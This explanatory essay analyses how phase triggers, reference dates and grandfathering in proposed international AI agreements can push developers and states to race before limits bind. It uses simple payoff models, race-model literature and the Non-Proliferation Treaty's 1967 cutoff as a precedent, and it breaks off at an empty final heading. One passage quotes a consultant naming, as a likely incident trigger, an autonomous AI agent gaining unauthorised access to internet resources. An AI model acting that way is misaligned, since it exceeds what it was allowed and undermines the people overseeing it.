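# Phase triggers in AI agreements: grandfathering and the incentive to race to the threshold

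## What a phase trigger is and how it can reward a race

A phase trigger is the condition that moves an agreement from one stage to the next. Negotiators divide an agreement into stages when they cannot yet settle or check everything they want from it. For artificial intelligence, a simple sequence would start with talks between governments to identify the dangers that worry them all. In the second stage, transparency, each government would declare its large data centres and biggest training runs and report serious accidents. The last stage, verified limits, would cap what developers may build and include inspections so that each side can confirm that the others comply.

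A phase trigger is the condition that determines when the parties to an agreement move from declarations to caps. Companies and governments can read this condition long before it applies, so they have time to act on it. If whoever is ahead when it takes effect gets better terms afterwards, the trigger gives them all a reason to speed up until then, even though negotiators wrote it to slow the race.

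Stages make particular sense for AI because the tools for verifying limits hardly exist. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of the whole field, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Even this proposal includes a staged version that builds up to the full treaty.

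### Dates, levels and events

A trigger can be a date, a measured level or an event.

Dates are the simplest triggers to write. According to Reuters, in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, and no company can hasten or delay it. But a date has no connection with danger, and by the time it comes, the technology may have advanced much more or much less than the drafters expected.

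A threshold is the measured level at which a rule begins to apply or a party gains a status. The most common measure in AI proposals is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Other proposals measure what a model can do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested checkpoints at defined levels of capability. When a model reached one, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it (NDTV Profit, *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, 2026).

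The two compute levels in the draft treaty sort training runs within an agreement that already applies. A clause that capped every developer once any one of them passed 10²⁷ FLOP would also use compute, but it would be a phase trigger because it would start a new phase. A developer that crosses one of the treaty's levels takes on the duties alone. One that crosses the phase trigger brings its rivals under the cap at the same moment and may still end up ahead of them.

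The remaining kind of trigger is an event. Many treaties, for example, enter into force once a set number of governments have ratified them. The United States and China are developing an AI example. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026) that a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. An event trigger of this sort therefore still needs a measured level for how serious an incident must be. It also depends on honest reporting, and a party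 that wants to avoid the next phase has a motive not to report incidents.

### When holdings count and when the limit binds

Two dates matter to anyone who might gain from a trigger. The reference date is when the parties count holdings or fix status, and it may fall before or after the rule is announced. The effective date is when the limit starts to bind.

Suppose two governments announce on 1 June 2027 that, from 1 January 2028, each country may hold no more AI chips than it held on 1 January 2027. Because the reference date has already passed, buying chips in July would not raise a country's allowance. If the reference date were instead 31 December 2027, each country would have seven months to buy itself a larger allowance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used a past date, reserving the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January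 1967.

A baseline is the past or future level of activity from which the parties calculate later quotas or cuts. It works like a reference date but covers a period. If each developer's quota is to be 80 per cent of its average yearly training compute in 2027 and 2028, every extra training run in those two years increases its later quota. To cover the time before a limit takes effect, negotiators can ask for a standstill, a promise not to improve one's position during negotiations or while the agreement awaits entry into force. A standstill is itself a limit, though, and the parties may be no better able to check it than the main one.

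### Rushing, stocking up and bunching

People who worry that an agreement will start a race often have different behaviour in mind, and it helps to keep three distortions apart.

A party may rush to gain a privileged status. If a treaty gives a permanent council seat to every state that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2027, a state whose largest model used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP has good reason to start a larger training run at once.

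A party may stock up before a limit takes effect. A company that expects a cap on chip purchases from January buys in the autumn what it would otherwise have bought over the next three years.

A party may also stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties above it, which economists call bunching. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP could cut it to 9.9 × 10²¹ and avoid approval and monitoring entirely.

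A "rush to the threshold" means speeding up an activity to cross a line, or to build up a stock, before a rule applies. The phrase covers both rushing for status and stocking up. In bunching, by contrast, the developer holds back to stay below a line. The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these behaviors may not affect the others. A reference date in the past ends the rush for status, because anyone who had not qualified by then no longer can. It does not prevent stocking up if the rule restricts new purchases but not existing holdings. Developers can also bunch below a line for as long as it stands, whatever dates the drafters chose.

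Bunching is not a failure if models above the line are dangerous and models below it are not, because a developer who stops short has done what the drafters wanted. It becomes a problem when the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model changes. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly raise the capability of models trained at any given scale, so a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP will yield a more capable model when the treaty takes effect than it does today, and potentially a much more capable one.

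### Lock-in without a rush

Lock-in happens when a rule preserves the ranking that existed when negotiators made the rule. A rush happens before a rule applies, while lock-in results from the rule itself and can occur without a rush. If governments announced tonight, with no warning, that no developer may train a larger model than the largest it had trained by yesterday, nobody could have rushed. Yesterday's leader would still keep its advantage in scale for as long as the rule lasted.

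The draft treaty contains a milder case. It bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets people keep using current AI systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so both already exceed that limit. A company with a model of that size could keep running it, but a newcomer could not train an equivalent one. The effect is weak for these two models because anyone can download their trained weights. It is stronger for models whose owners keep the weights private. The draft does not favour the leaders in every respect, however. Its drafters list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks, presumably because followers could catch up while the leader is held at the limit.

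An agreement can fix political rank as firmly as technical rank. The United States and China would be the initial members of the draft's Executive Council, which could admit others later. Inspecting a suspected site would require the council's consensus, so either founder could block an inspection, even on its own soil. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised a similar objection when Amodei proposed that leading developers in democracies agree on standards and speed limits. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Gomez argued that a few powerful laboratories in one country would end up setting the limits for everyone. He has an interest in the matter because he leads a smaller competitor, but his objection would apply even if no one had raced.

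How much lock-in matters depends largely on the exit condition, which determines when a limit is relaxed or ends. A ranking that lasts six months may do a follower little harm. Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

### Why drafters grandfather all the same

Grandfathering lets those who had or did something before a rule took effect continue on easier terms than newcomers. It is one of the main routes to lock-in, and if parties expect it, it also gives them a reason to rush to qualify. Drafters still use it for two reasons.

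One reason to accommodate those ahead is that they can refuse to join, and a limit without them achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, it might take about six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up, and that a pact between the two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They conclude that the treaty must accommodate both powers' strategic interests. Amodei makes a similar appeal to leaders by comparing speed limits on AI to Cold War missile caps, which he says reduced the potential for destruction while leaving each side its deterrent. On this view, a leader can accept an agreement because it leaves most of its position intact.

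The other reason is that undoing past investment is costly. Companies have already paid for their chips and data centres, and people rely on the models that run in them. While a ban on the next model withholds benefits that nobody has yet, a ban on existing models would immediately take working tools from their users, and the drafters would face opposition from all of them at once.

But followers can refuse too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA cites, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has a great deal to lose from a freeze. A concession that persuades the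 leader to join may therefore deter the follower, so a drafter who needs both has to offer the follower something as well.

Grandfathering also gives developers a reason to cross the next threshold early, because they have seen a rule exempt those already past the last one.

### Where AI talks stand in December 2026

These questions have become practical because developers and governments are discussing how to pace frontier AI, which means slowing the most advanced systems enough for safety work to keep up. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and in the following days other industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, said development should slow. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable but proposed legislation. The legislation would require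 a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could advance to its own successor without human intervention, and would let regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026).

Governments have gone less far. The American commitments are voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the document that the White House and leading companies released in the autumn as a path towards self-regulation. The United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans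 must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), and President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

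There is no binding international limit on the scale or pace of frontier AI development, and no one has fixed a reference date for a future one, so developers must plan without knowing what will count. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment, La Nación reports. If a later agreement favoured developers whose largest models were already in training on 31 December 2026, Anthropic could lose its place because of that delay. With a reference date in mid-2027, the delay might make no difference. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, advises policymakers to avoid measures that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and a trigger can do this through its choice of date alone.

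## Working out whether a proposed trigger rewards a rush

Whether a trigger penalises caution in this way depends on what a developer gains by hurrying and what hurrying costs it. A drafter can put the comparison into one inequality. An actor, whether a company or a government, rushes when

a × (p1 − p0) × V > c

Here a is the chance that the agreement takes effect. The actor's chance of crossing the threshold in time is p1 if it rushes and p0 if it keeps to its normal pace. V is the value of the status it gains by crossing, and c is the downside of rushing, including extra spending, added risk of an accident and any penalty.

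The difference p1 − p0 shows which developers have the most reason to rush. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of crossing anyway can add at most five percentage points by hurrying, and so can a distant follower whose chance is only 5 per cent at full speed. The temptation is greatest for developers just below the threshold, so a drafter should run the test separately for each major developer.

V is how much better off a developer is with the status than without it once the agreement applies, so harsh terms for outsiders raise V as much as generous terms for insiders. The cost c is net of what the developer can earn by selling the model that a larger training run produces. If c is zero or negative, the developer would speed up even without an agreement, and redrafting the trigger will not stop it.

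### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a treaty is certain to take effect, and every developer that has trained a model above a set size within the next twelve months may go on training models of that size. One developer has a 20 per cent chance of reaching that size in time at its normal pace and a 60 per cent chance if it rushes. That right is worth 100 to it, and rushing would cost 25. Rushing raises the expected value of the right by 40, which is more than the cost, so the developer rushes. The table changes one feature of the trigger at a time.

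| Change to the trigger | Expected gain from rushing | Decision at a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 100 = 40 | Rushes |
| Halve the value of the status | 1 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 50 = 20 | Keeps its pace |
| Shorten the interval so that p1 = 0.4 | 1 × (0.4 − 0.2) × 100 = 20 | Keeps its pace |
| Set a past date so that p1 = p0 | 1 × 0 × 100 = 0 | Keeps its pace |

All three changes stop the rush, but they differ in how well they work if the drafter's estimate is wrong. If the right is worth 130, more than the drafter estimated, halving it still leaves a gain of 26, so the developer rushes. If the cutoff date is in the past, the gain is zero whatever the right is worth.

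A shorter interval is the least dependable of the three because it leaves less time to cross even at the normal pace, so p0 falls along with p1. If p0 drops to 0.1, the gain is 30 and the developer still rushes. A tight deadline may also leave only the more dangerous ways of hurrying, since nobody can build a data centre in three months but a developer can skip a month of safety tests.

A drafter can also deter a rush by raising its cost, c, which would have to exceed 40 in the example. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities. It finds that private liability raises the cost of unsafe deployment, while sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first. In the inequality, liability raises c and sharing the prize lowers V.

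### When two rivals both rush

Now suppose two developers are rivals, and a treaty reserves one privileged place, again worth 100, for whichever has the larger model on the reference date. If both rush or neither does, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of the place and the follower 40 per cent. If only one rushes, its chance rises by 30 percentage points and its rival's falls by the same amount. Rushing still costs 25. Each cell gives the leader's expected result, then the follower's.

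| | Follower keeps its pace | Follower rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its pace | 60, 40 | 30, 45 |
| Leader rushes | 65, 10 | 35, 15 |

The leader and the follower each gain 5 by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush. Each spends 25, but their chances stay at 60 and 40 per cent, the same as at the normal pace. Both would prefer a mutual promise to hold back, but each would gain by breaking it unless the other could check.

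Accident risk makes the result worse. Suppose 10 of the 25 is the harm a developer expects from an accident that its own rush makes more likely, and that the accident would hurt its rival equally. When both rush, each loses another 10 because of the other's rush, which leaves the leader with 25 and the follower with 5. Neither can avoid that extra loss by slowing down, so it does not affect the choice of whether to rush.

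This is why a drafter should be careful about counting a catastrophe as a deterrent. *Strategic Preemption* describes a "cancellation effect": if total loss is equally likely whether or not an actor waits, its size does not affect the decision. c should include only the part of the risk that the actor's own restraint would remove. That part may be substantial for a company with one reckless rival, but close to nothing for a company with ten.

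### Why progress in the talks can strengthen the rush

The remaining term, a, is the developer's estimate of the chance that the agreement takes effect, so negotiators can encourage a rush by making progress. Take the single developer from earlier, with its added chance of 0.4, a prize of 100 and a cost of 25. If it thinks the agreement has an even chance of taking effect, its expected gain from rushing is 20 and it keeps its pace. If a successful summit raises its estimate to 90 per cent, the gain is 36 and it rushes, even though the text of the agreement hasn't changed. The switch comes at 62.5 per cent.

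*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) finds a related effect in a model of peace talks without a mediator. For a given distribution of military strength, the talks improve the chances of peace. But the prospect of talks also makes it less damaging to get into a dispute, so states arm more, and the overall incidence of war rises. The mechanism differs from the one in the inequality, because those states arm for disputes in general, while a rushing developer wants a status that the agreement itself confers. In both cases, though, an institution that works well once positions are fixed can worsen the positions people take up beforehand. The paper also identifies a form of third-party mediation that brokers peace and keeps militarisation to a minimum, so the problem depends on how the talks are set up.

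Carbon markets offer some evidence that people act on how likely a deal seems. Beccherle and Tirole (2011), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, note that the price of European emission permits fell by 21 per cent in 2009 as a satisfactory climate agreement came to look unlikely. The recession may explain part of that fall. Beccherle and Tirole put more weight on the 9 per cent drop immediately after the Copenhagen conference, which ended without binding cuts.

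Talks can become more credible without encouraging a rush if the drafters have already removed the reward for crossing, either by setting a past reference date or by giving latecomers equal terms. V or p1 − p0 is then zero, so a higher a adds no incentive to rush. A penalty written into the agreement also deters more as the agreement becomes more likely. The incentive grows when talks gain credibility while the terms for leaders are still open or generous. Drafters therefore have reason to settle the reference date early, before most people expect the talks to succeed.

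### Racing before anyone names a date

A past date removes the incentive to race only for developers who learn about the date after it has passed, a limit the table does not show. Developers who expect some future agreement to favour whoever is ahead can start racing years earlier, without knowing which date or threshold the drafters will choose.

The same inequality covers this case if its terms are defined more broadly. Let a be the chance that some later agreement rewards leaders, and let p1 and p0 be the chances of being among them on the date that agreement uses. With a at 0.4 and the other numbers unchanged, the gain is 16 and the developer keeps its pace. Suppose governments then conclude an agreement in a related field that lets the leaders keep their position. The developer raises its estimate of a to 0.7, the gain becomes 28, and it rushes. If the next AI agreement uses a past date,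 it will come too late to prevent that rush and may even ratify the result.

Leaders can expect favourable terms even where no clause grants them any status, because others need their signature. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model an AI agreement between two powers that chips with built-in controls would help to verify. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A power stays in the agreement if

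value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

They take a payoff of 1.5 for winning and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as plausible values. The agreement then holds as long as neither side thinks it has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning by defecting first. They apply the same reasoning to the decision to join, when one side may already be well ahead, and suggest that if the leading side is reluctant, the other could offer it concessions.

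On those figures, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing, so it needs a concession worth at least 0.08 to sign. At 90 per cent it expects about 1.22 and needs 0.22. Improving its odds by ten points before the talks therefore nearly triples the concession it can ask for. Aarne and Petrie warn that the results are sensitive to the value of winning, and they treat defeat by a rival state as equal to catastrophe, an assumption they consider unrealistic. Neither choice changes the direction of the effect.

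Beccherle and Tirole work out this problem most fully, for climate policy. Their model has two regions and two periods. In the first period each region chooses its own policy, such as a pollution standard or investment in clean equipment. A lax choice makes it more expensive to cut emissions later. In the second period the regions negotiate emission levels and a payment between them. Each region receives what it would have had without an agreement, plus a share of the gain from agreement that depends on its bargaining power.

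The payoffs from failed talks give each region a reason to misbehave early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each region would get 10 without a deal, and that with a deal they would have 30 to divide. If they split the gain equally, each ends up with 15. Suppose instead that region A first fills its territory with coal plants, so that failed talks would leave B with only 4 while A still gets 10. The plants also lower the total available under a deal to 28. The gain from agreement is now 14, and each region gets half of it, so A receives 17 and B receives 11. A is better off by 2 for having built the plants, even though they reduced the world's total by 2.

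Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect, and it is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power. A weak region has a different reason to be lax. It will capture little of the gain from a deal, so it plans largely as if there will be no deal, in which case it would emit more and have less use for clean equipment. They call this effort substitution. When each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, a region that has committed itself to high emissions also pushes the other to cut its own.

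Emissions after a delayed agreement are always higher than if the regions had reached a binding deal at the start. Whether late talks are better than no talks depends on the case. In an example about replacing polluting equipment, regions invest as much beforehand as they would if they expected no talks, so the deal still lowers emissions. When regions can sell permits in advance for later use, they issue permits that they would not have issued without the prospect of a deal. Under some simplifying assumptions, including demand that falls linearly with price, these extra permits cancel the entire negotiated cut. In other examples, emissions are higher than if the regions had never negotiated.

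This model has no threshold or reference date. The regions distort their policies only because they expect to bargain later, so a past date would not correct the distortion. For AI, V therefore includes both the status that a rule grants and the bargaining strength that comes from being ahead, and a past date can remove only the status. Beccherle and Tirole argue that if an ambitious treaty is impossible now, countries should at least agree to limit the advance sale and banking of permits. The AI equivalent would be a standstill on whatever most strengthens a party's bargaining position, perhaps new data centres of the largest size.

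The comparison with AI is imperfect. The climate model assumes that negotiations will happen and succeed, and that regions can pay each other freely. A country may also value being ahead in AI for its own sake, whereas a region gains no supremacy by polluting more than its neighbour, so the early race could be stronger than the model predicts.

### How rivalry and information change the risk

The danger a rush adds depends on how much each side would lose by coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than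 causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team does not mind who wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (enmity × number of teams)

or zero if that comes out negative. The symbol μ measures how much capability matters in the race compared with cutting corners. With μ at 1, enmity at 1 and two teams, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

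Enmity corresponds to V in the drafter's test, since both measure the gap between coming first and coming second. A trigger that gives leaders a large prize therefore has the same effect as making the rivals more hostile. The model also supports the worry about tight deadlines. If rivals have no time to build capability, the outcome depends more on who cuts corners. This is equivalent to lowering μ, which raises the chance of disaster.

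Less intuitively, disaster becomes more likely when every team knows every other team's capability. With two teams, and μ and enmity both at 1, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The top team sets its safety according to how close the runner-up is, and cuts it heavily in a tight race. At half the enmity the chance is still about 42 per cent, compared with zero when no team knows any team's capability.

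This complicates a staged agreement, because declarations usually come before caps. If developers publish the size of their training runs while a future threshold still rewards those who cross it, each can see how close its rivals are. Inspectors could instead keep the figures confidential until the reference date has passed. But the model includes neither an agreement nor verification, and the paper acknowledges that secrecy can obstruct the trust an agreement needs. The paper also finds that when enmity is low and capability carries little weight, public knowledge of every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own. The result is a reason to be careful about the order of the stages, but it does not show that transparency is a mistake.

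### When a follower would refuse to pause

Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody always wins, which leaves no room for a pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead a state to stop work on superintelligence. Their non-peer-reviewed preprint models a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

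A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states C. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

where r is the 15 per cent risk, σ is uncertainty about the technology and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The authors take W = 1 and σ = 0.1 for a contest between well-informed enemies. Putting those values into the formula for two equally matched states, each will join a pause once it thinks a catastrophe would cost at least 1.6 times what victory is worth. Each would pause alone, against a rival that races, only at about 8.9 times. In between, the outcome depends on trust, because both prefer a joint pause to a race but neither wants to be the only one to stop.

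When one state has a large lead, the two states pause at different values of C. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses once C reaches about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused, because it sees that pause as its only chance to overtake. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold to about 2.2. In this model, then, better terms for the laggard make a joint pause possible at a level of fear that would otherwise be too low.

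The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on expert surveys, and the results depend on it. If the risk were 5 per cent, two equal states would join a pause only once C reached about 2.9, compared with 1.6 at 15 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about catastrophe than *Strategic Preemption* does because they assume that one state's pause lowers the risk. In their model, the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster, so a worse catastrophe gives a state more reason to pause. Under the cancellation effect, one party's restraint does not change that chance. Which assumption fits depends on how many others would carry on, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

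In their model, one state still wins in the end after a joint pause, and the pause locks in each state's odds. Their paper does not discuss this, but it is the model's most important feature for someone drafting a trigger. With W at 1, the laggard can expect 0.12 from a joint pause if it enters 88 to 12 behind, and 0.5 if it enters level, so drawing level beforehand would be worth 0.38 of the prize. The states in the model cannot do this, because the gap is fixed and they choose only once, but real states with a year's warning could try.

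Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, since expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes suggest that people take the danger more seriously. In the drafter's test, growing concern raises a, because an agreement becomes more likely, but it also raises c for any actor that believes its own rush adds to the danger. These effects work in opposite directions, and which is larger will differ between developers.

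### The numbers nobody has measured

None of these models gives a drafter the values to put into the inequality. Beccherle and Tirole treat the later negotiation as certain, so they do not estimate a. Armstrong and colleagues do not model an agreement, and Roussel and colleagues do not model an announcement or a waiting period before the pause. As a result, none of the three measures p1 − p0, the amount by which a rush would improve a developer's chance of crossing a line by a given day. All three derive what rational actors would do and include no observations of actual behaviour. They also treat each state, region or team as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

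Researchers have begun to test such races on people. The main result of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), stated in its title, is consistent with the idea that a laggard has the most to gain from cutting corners. But volunteers in an idealised game are in a very different position from a company with billions of dollars invested, so evidence on the size of real rushes has to come from measured cases in other fields. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) addresses the separate problem of how long a verified pause could last as computing power grows.

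A drafter who lacks exact values can still use the test by rearranging it. The actor rushes if p1 − p0 is greater than c / (a × V). Suppose rushing would cost a developer about a quarter of what the status is worth, and the agreement has an 80 per cent chance of taking effect. The break-even point is then about 31 percentage points. Engineers who know the developer's chips, power supply and training schedule can estimate whether rushing for twelve months would raise its chance of qualifying by more than that. If their estimates run from 10 to 20 points, the trigger is probably safe for that developer. If they run from 20 to 50, the drafter should change the trigger, because wrongly judging it safe would start the race that the agreement is meant to prevent.

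## Setting the reference date in the past, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did

The best-known agreement with a reference date in the past is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and a few have different duties. Article IX(3) separates the two groups by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967.

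Under this sentence, a state must have both built and set off a device before 1967, so an untested bomb does not count. Shaker, who had been a member of Egypt's delegation to the talks, lists the five states that qualify in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980): the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China.

Qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state brought advantages. The treaty forbids every other member to make nuclear explosives and requires it to accept international inspection. It does not require the five to give up their weapons by any fixed date, and each of them that has joined can block any amendment. Shaker adds that American law barred states outside the category from receiving help in designing nuclear weapons, although only Britain had ever received such help. These advantages made V large in the drafter's inequality, so a future deadline could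 have started a race.

### How the date got into the text

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001). The first formal draft of the treaty came ten months later. A committee of eighteen nations, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the treaty in Geneva. Successive drafts used quite different criteria for which states counted as nuclear powers.

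| Text | What made a state nuclear | When it counted |
|---|---|---|
| American draft, 17 August 1965 | Independent power to use nuclear weapons | A date, left blank |
| Soviet draft, 24 September 1965 | Possessing nuclear weapons | No date |
| American amendments, 21 March 1966 | Controlling nuclear weapons | A date, left blank |
| American compilation of articles, 4 January 1967 | No definition | No date |
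| Joint American and Soviet draft, 24 August 1967 | Having manufactured and exploded a device | Before 1 January 1967 |

The joint draft was technically two identical drafts that the co-chairs introduced separately, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. When they did so, the reference date was nearly eight months old. A government that read the draft could do nothing to earn the privileged status, so it had no deadline to beat. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. The definition did not change in that time, according to *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a former Soviet diplomat.

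This argument would fail if the reference date had circulated before it passed, but the available drafts suggest that it had not. The State Department's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) is a compilation of treaty articles dated 4 January, three days after the reference date. It uses the term "nuclear-weapon State" throughout but never defines it. American officials discussed the compilation with the West German ambassador on 13 January 1967.

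Some governments probably learned the date before August. When the State Department sent the joint draft to its embassies, it noted that the accompanying explanation included material already circulated to NATO members. Allies may have seen the definition in the spring or summer, though by then the date had passed. Somebody could also have suggested 1 January 1967 in conversation late in 1966, but a few weeks' notice would have helped only a country that already had a bomb ready to test.

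The State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) justified the reference date by pointing to a United Nations resolution from late 1966, in which the General Assembly urgently appealed to all states to avoid any step that would spread nuclear weapons or hamper an agreement while the treaty was under negotiation. The appeal had no inspectors or penalties behind it. The reference date later gave it some effect, because a state that had ignored the appeal and tested a bomb in the spring of 1967 would not have gained status as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. A drafter can follow this model by choosing a past date close to a public request for restraint. The date then looks less like a trick, since anyone who acted later had some warning.

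However, every delegation could see from August 1965 that some kind of cutoff was coming, because the American draft contained the words "as of" followed by a blank space. A state could have spent the next sixteen months trying to explode a device before anyone filled in the blank. No sixth country exploded one in that time, but the use of a past date cannot explain this, because nobody yet knew the date.

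### The loophole that a fixed date closed

The Soviet draft of 1965 classified parties by whether they possessed nuclear weapons but set no date for possession. Britain's representative objected in July 1966 that a state could then delay ratifying until it had built its own weapons, and join as a nuclear power. Timerbaev gives a similar reason for the final wording. During the negotiations, it seemed possible that a state could make nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect and move into the nuclear category.

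India conducted its first nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974. Under an open definition, it could have stayed outside the treaty until then and joined on the same terms as China. Every other capable country would have had the same option for as long as the treaty was open to new members. An open definition is therefore worse than a deadline in one respect, because the rush to qualify ends when a deadline passes. An open definition also penalises early ratification, because a state that ratifies promptly gives up the chance to qualify.

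Because the date was fixed, a country that tested later could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would bar it from making more of the weapons it already had. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the American arms control agency, confirmed this reading to the US Senate. To join, such a country would have to stop making nuclear weapons or persuade the members to amend the definition. Shaker thought both outcomes far-fetched when he wrote.

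The treaty's past reference date still left a way for a new state to acquire nuclear-weapon status, by succession. In January 1967, the West German ambassador asked American officials whether a future United States of Europe could have nuclear weapons. They replied that a federated European state would automatically succeed to the nuclear status of a member such as Britain or France, provided that it controlled its own defence and the foreign policy bearing on its security. They did not consider this a forbidden transfer, because the new state would be the old one's successor. An AI agreement with a past reference date would face the same question much sooner, since companies merge far more often than countries do. If the status passes to whoever buys a qualifying developer, a newcomer that can no longer race for it can still buy it, and others could infer its value from the price.

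The NPT's drafters were lucky in a way that AI negotiators cannot count on. China's first nuclear explosion came nine years and seven months before India's, so any reference date between October 1964 and August 1967 would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. No country built and tested its first bomb in the first half of 1967, so choosing January rather than June as the cutoff excluded nobody.

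In frontier AI, several developers may pass the same level of training compute within a few months. A date eight months in the past would probably fall in the middle of such a group, and the developers that passed the level after that date would have invested in good faith. Drafters could look for a gap, meaning a level that some developers had clearly passed and the next developer was far from reaching. If there is no gap, they must choose between a date that excludes developers that invested recently and one recent enough to include them. If developers expect a recent date, they have an incentive to rush to pass the level before the date is announced.

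### Did India miss a deadline?

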